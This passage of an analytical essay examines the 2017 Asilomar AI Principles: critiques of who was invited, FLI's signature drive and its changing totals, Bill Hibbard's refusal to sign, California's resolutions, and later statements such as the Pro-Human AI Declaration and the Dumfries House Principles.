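Blue and Hogan's mistake about attendance weakens their own case, because a meeting of 156 is far more exclusive than one of 1,000. Their mistake about Whittaker weakens it more, because she and Crawford both attended, so they can't say that FLI shut out critics of the industry. But the other five scholars they name, Emily Bender, Meredith Broussard, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Safiya Noble, do not appear on FLI's list. This complaint relies partly on hindsight, since the books they cite by Noble and Buolamwini came out after the meeting, in 2018 and 2023. They are right, more broadly, that members of the public who weren't invited had no say in the agenda or the text.

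Blue and Hogan's charge about longtermism is partly right. William MacAskill, who coined the word, attended, as did at least 22 people from safety and existential-risk organisations. FLI also chose the topics and wrote the first list of principles, so it is fair to say it set the agenda. Blue and Hogan think this agenda drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing and from the companies responsible. The resulting principles were more mixed, since only five of the 23 come under longer-term issues, and others deal with privacy, courts and weapons.

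On industry control, they write that the people and institutions coordinating the process all had vested financial interests in AI. This is too sweeping, since four of the seven members of the organising committee were university professors without a company post. Their better evidence is a 2008 warning from Paul Berg, the geneticist behind the 1974 moratorium. He wrote that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". If Aguirre was right about where the advances were coming from, corporate scientists already dominated AI before the conference began.

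### Rules for oneself and rules for others

Hurlbut has a more basic objection to the Asilomar model, which inviting different people would not resolve. He argues that scientists who govern themselves may secure public acquiescence and their own autonomy for a while, but end up creating "reactive distrust". Blue and Hogan summarise his earlier work as arguing that, in a democracy, technology should be shaped by a shared idea of the public good, and not only by the people who stand to profit from it. Hurlbut is writing about biology, and any public distrust of AI would be hard to trace to 23 non-binding principles. But his argument about who is entitled to decide doesn't depend on his prediction of distrust.

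In 2000 many of the organisers of the 1975 genetics conference attended a follow-up meeting with philosophers, historians, lawyers and officials. According to Blue and Hogan, those present agreed that the original model was no longer appropriate. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. FLI adopted the format for AI in 2017, when commercial interests in the field were already strong.

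The format is still in use. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The conference secretariat then adopted a set of principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Other organisers have also held closed meetings, but with different kinds of guests. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* describes a gathering of about 90 political, community and thought leaders in New Orleans in January 2026. The resulting declaration's backers include a teachers' union, a group of Christian leaders and Steve Bannon, and are politically far more varied than FLI's guests in 2017.

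Inviting more kinds of people can also make it less clear who has agreed to do what. The 2025 summit on biotechnology had 300 participants from 25 countries, including Indigenous organisations and early-career researchers, though the public was still mostly an audience. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the summit's 27 entreaties with the statement of 1975. The geneticists in 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which the National Institutes of Health could turn into guidelines for the whole field. The entreaties are requests to other people, so signing one doesn't commit the signer to anything.

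Some of the AI principles are promises by developers, while others are requests to other people, and the case for letting developers write them is much stronger for the promises. Only developers can commit themselves to cooperating on safety, as principle 5 asks, and outsiders lose little if developers draft that commitment among themselves. But sharing the prosperity that AI creates, as principle 15 asks, would take decisions by governments and voters. Principle 18, on autonomous weapons, also depends on other people. Stilgoe pointed out in the podcast that those who control the armed forces, not the innovators, have to act on such weapons. Knowing how the systems work gives a developer no special authority to decide how to divide wealth or when to go to war, and few of the people with that authority had a vote at Asilomar.

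## The signature drive and the claim of consensus

Only attendees could vote on the principles, but anyone could sign them. The Future of Life Institute posted the principles on its website with a form inviting readers to "Add your name to the list", and it sorts signatories into "AI/Robotics Researchers" and "Other Endorsers". In the final survey, an attendee could support 20 principles and reject three, but a signature covers all 23, so someone with the same views had to endorse them all or not sign.

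The invitation to sign soon spread outside the field. CSER asked visitors to its website to consider signing. A mailing-list member using the name Ceci wrote about having signed the day before and invited the other subscribers to sign too. Open letters normally spread this way, so the number of signatures includes anyone who heard of the principles, liked them and signed.

### Checking the names

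Next to the signatory list for its 2015 letter on research priorities, the Future of Life Institute (2016) says that it confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each name. Some signatures are also labelled "verified", which, according to a similar page from the institute, means that staff have been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration that they signed.

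FLI doesn't say when it introduced these checks, so they may not all have been in place in January 2017. They should catch most jokes and repeat entries, but none of them tests whether a signatory is a researcher, a label people presumably chose themselves. The Leiden Declaration, by contrast, helps readers look up who signed. On its *Sign the Declaration* page, people sign through ORCID, a public register of researchers, or through a link sent to their email address. A badge next to the name then links to the ORCID profile or shows the university's email domain.

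### The totals

| Date | Researchers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2017 | not given | not given | over 1,500 |
| Early press coverage, 2017 | 880 | about 1,400 | nearly 2,300 |
| 3 February 2017 | not given | not given | 2,515 |
| Undated, before August 2018 | 1,200 | 2,342 | 3,542 |
| August 2018 | not given | not given | more than 3,800 |
| June 2023 | 1,797 | 3,923 | 5,720 |

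CSER published the first total and Gizmodo the second. The last row comes from a California resolution in the bill tracker of the news organisation CalMatters (*ACR 96*, 2023).

FLI's page shows two of these totals. The counter at the top reads 5,720, but the text near the bottom still lists 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, or 3,542 in all. The text must be older, because FLI was already claiming more than 3,800 signatories in August 2018. The page is dated 11 August 2017, but the list must have appeared earlier, because the first press coverage came six months before that date.

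The signature counter is also out of date, or people have stopped signing. It matches the June 2023 figures exactly, although the form was open throughout. It still stood at 5,720 when an FLI statement from autumn 2025 had passed 106,000 signatures.

Signing was fastest at the start, and within four weeks of the conference the list had 44 percent of its current names. Researchers made up a smaller share of later signatories, so their share of the list fell from about 38 percent in the first press coverage to 31 percent in 2023.

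### A petition and a poll

The list of signatories doesn't show what other researchers thought of the principles. Nobody knows how many read them and decided against signing, or how many never saw them. There is also no agreed number of AI researchers to compare the signatories with, partly because, as Patrick Lin pointed out, the field has no clear boundary. The share who signed would be 18 percent if there were 10,000 researchers in 2023, but less than 2 percent if there were 100,000.

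A poll counts everyone in its sample, including people who disagree or take neither side, whereas a petition records only the supporters who sign it. FLI's poll for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement it launched in 2026, found that 69 percent of respondents wanted to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely, 9 percent disagreed, and 22 percent took neither side.

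The Asilomar total is therefore a minimum. It is good evidence that more than a thousand self-described AI or robotics researchers were willing to sign a text mentioning superintelligence and existential risk, though not that most researchers agreed. So many signatures make it hard to dismiss those concerns as confined to a few outsiders.

For some purposes, who signed matters more than how many signed. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. A journalist can ask a laboratory head who signed about principle 5, on not cutting corners on safety, regardless of what the rest of the field thinks of it.

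### Bill Hibbard's refusal

On 1 February 2017, Bill Hibbard, who had written on the safety and ethics of AI, announced that he would not sign the principles and explained why in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017). He had been a guest at FLI's Puerto Rico conference in 2015 and had signed its letter on autonomous weapons, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar.

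Two of the 23 principles require transparency, one when an AI system causes harm and the other when it takes part in a judicial decision. Hibbard thought this much too narrow. He wanted developers of all advanced AI systems to tell the public what the systems were for and how they worked. He argued that people would have no other way to learn how AI was affecting their lives, because many of the systems' actions would be too complex and subtle to notice.

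He also thought that the vagueness of the other principles made transparency more necessary. People disagree about human values and about what makes a society healthy, so somebody has to decide what principles 10, 11 and 17 mean in practice. Without transparency, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to decide reasonably. He thought principles 14 and 15, on sharing the benefits of AI, could turn out to mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of AI systems. Principle 12 gives people control over the data they generate but not over how others use it. He especially worried about talking machines that become constant companions and can then manipulate their users' political opinions.

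Hibbard answered the worry that openness would teach bad people to build dangerous AI by arguing that supposedly good companies also hide misconduct in secret software, as Volkswagen did with its emissions. He said governments could detect secret AI projects by their use of computing power and electricity and their need to gather data from the world. He accepted that companies and countries would complain about losing a competitive advantage, but thought the stakes were too high for that to decide the matter.

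He had argued for such transparency in a 2016 article with David Hanson, Ben Goertzel and others. Hanson founded Hanson Robotics, and Goertzel chaired a conference series on artificial general intelligence. If FLI had invited him, Hanson or Goertzel, he wrote, "we could have advocated for a strong transparency principle". The principle would probably have failed, since the attendees from companies could have blocked it on their own and most of their employers had trade secrets to protect. But the breakout groups would have had to discuss it, and they might have widened principle 7.

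Hibbard thought signing the list meant accepting what it left out. Lin had an objection at least as basic, but he signed because the principles seemed to him to be heading in the right direction. In his interview with Conn, he complained that principles 1 and 14 implicitly rely on consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong. That view could justify severely harming a small group if everyone else gained enough. The signature total includes Lin but not Hibbard, although both approved of much of the list and had serious reservations.

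### From "others" to "leaders"

In 2018 California assemblyman Kevin Kiley asked the state legislature to support the principles. He relied heavily on who was behind them, telling Techwire that "leading AI researchers" had created the list and that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed it. His resolution, the California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), claims the endorsement of "more than 1,200 of the world's leading AI researchers". The resolution passed the Assembly in June, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), and LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) records a Senate vote of 39 to 0 on 30 August.

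FLI then added the legislature to its list of endorsers and described the principles as the most widely adopted of their kind. But Kiley had justified the resolution by pointing to the earlier signatures, so the legislature's support was not independent evidence of agreement.

A second, almost identical resolution followed in 2023. By then, the signatories FLI's page calls "others" were being described as "leaders in government, industry, and academia from across the globe". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96 (Hoover)* (2023), a staff analysis, counts almost 4,000 of these leaders and almost 1,800 of "the world's leading AI researchers". These descriptions cover every signatory, including any first-year graduate student who signed as a researcher and any subscriber to Ceci's mailing list who signed with no connection to AI.

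No one had registered support or opposition with the committee. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to 0 on its consent calendar, which is for uncontested measures. On 23 August 2023 the Senate sent it to the judiciary committee, where it stopped, and CalMatters lists it as failed. But *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, says that California enacted it on 30 November 2024. That was the last day of the two-year session, so this seems to be the date the resolution expired, not the date it was adopted. California has endorsed the principles only through its 2018 resolution.

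FLI also cited the principles in its open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter described the principles as "widely-endorsed" and quoted principle 20, which says advanced AI should be managed with "commensurate care and resources". The principles were widely endorsed, but the letter's demand was much more specific, and someone could endorse principle 20 and still think a pause unnecessary or harmful. That May, a California lawmaker copied much of the letter, including the claim of wide endorsement, into a resolution urging the federal government to impose a moratorium. The resolution failed after reaching its first committee, according to CalMatters (2023).

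The Future of Life Institute still calls the principles widely endorsed, and says people broadly recognise them as "formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance. The explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* goes further and says they "expressed a consensus among leading figures" in research and industry. Thousands of signatures are enough to call the principles widely endorsed, but a claim of consensus also requires knowing how many leading figures disagreed. Only the final survey measured disagreement, and FLI had chosen the people surveyed.

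### Norms without penalties

Even a list that most researchers never signed might influence what they do. Lin told Gizmodo that people underestimate norms and too quickly ask for "the fangs of law". His example was the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. He said the United States had not signed it but was "so far" abiding by it, because breaking such a strong norm would have severe political and economic consequences.

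Unlike most of the Asilomar principles, the landmine norm concerns a particular weapon, and other governments can condemn a country that uses it. It is much harder to condemn a company for failing to benefit "as many people as possible", since nobody can say when it has failed. Lin's argument works better for principle 8, on explaining judicial decisions, and perhaps for principle 5 if laboratories agree on safety standards. Gizmodo also raised the possibility that a company making enormous profits from a dangerous system might not care about global condemnation.

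Lin told Conn that principles are much better than nothing, but that "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if they are the main defence. He thought they might postpone a disaster but wouldn't stop many people from doing bad things.

### Three later statements

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, from autumn 2025, calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in", so it treats agreement as something still to be achieved. FLI's entry for the statement names no drafters and describes no vote, so the only approval on record is the signatures, which had reached 134,015 by 2026. They don't show that either condition has been met, and they don't have to, because the prohibition would stay in place without a consensus. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support is enough.

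In March 2026 FLI announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration as the work of a broad political coalition. In *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) writes that the declaration's 33 principles were drafted at several in-person workshops and that the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify them. He doesn't say who attended the workshops, how the coalition voted or what it rejected.

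FLI evidently had a large part in the wording. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats a sentence from Asilomar's principle 16, "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and extends principle 7 so that people can also find out who is responsible for a harm. Its principle on superintelligence is nearly the same as FLI's 2025 statement. At least 14 of the individual endorsers work for FLI. No leading AI developer is among the endorsing organisations. The list of organisations is loosely edited, with several appearing twice and one entered only as "Self".

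One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, published a note with its signature saying that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. The Asilomar form didn't allow signatories to add such a note.

The coalition's poll of likely voters also gave it evidence about people who had not chosen to endorse anything. The most popular of the 33 principles, that humanity must remain in control of AI, won 83 percent support, so none would have met Asilomar's 90 percent rule among these voters. This is partly because ordinary voters are more often unsure than conference guests, but it also suggests that 90 percent agreement is unusual outside a selected group. The poll had its own bias, since one question made people choose between human control with accountability and speed with minimal regulation, which left no good answer for voters who wanted both control and speed.

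The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 again came out of a closed meeting. King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The text then "evolved through further confidential discussions" run by the Ditchley Foundation, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Contributors came from companies including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and civil society.

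It is less clear who approved the ten principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the companies signatories and says Ditchley drafted the text, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that there is no list of signatories. Ditchley's announcement supports Faisal. It refers to people who "contributed to the development" of the principles and quotes an OpenAI executive welcoming them, which commits the company to less than signing would. The announcement mentions no vote, threshold or rejected draft, so Ditchley has told the public less about how people reached agreement than FLI did in 2017.

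The King acknowledged robust debate and some disagreement during the drafting but did not say which principles were disputed, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). Some of the supporting text is more concrete than most of the Asilomar list. Under the accountability principle, for example, people should be able to appeal to a human against the gravest decisions made with AI's help, in areas such as health and justice. Stuart Russell, who helped organise the Asilomar conference, welcomed the King's principles but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.
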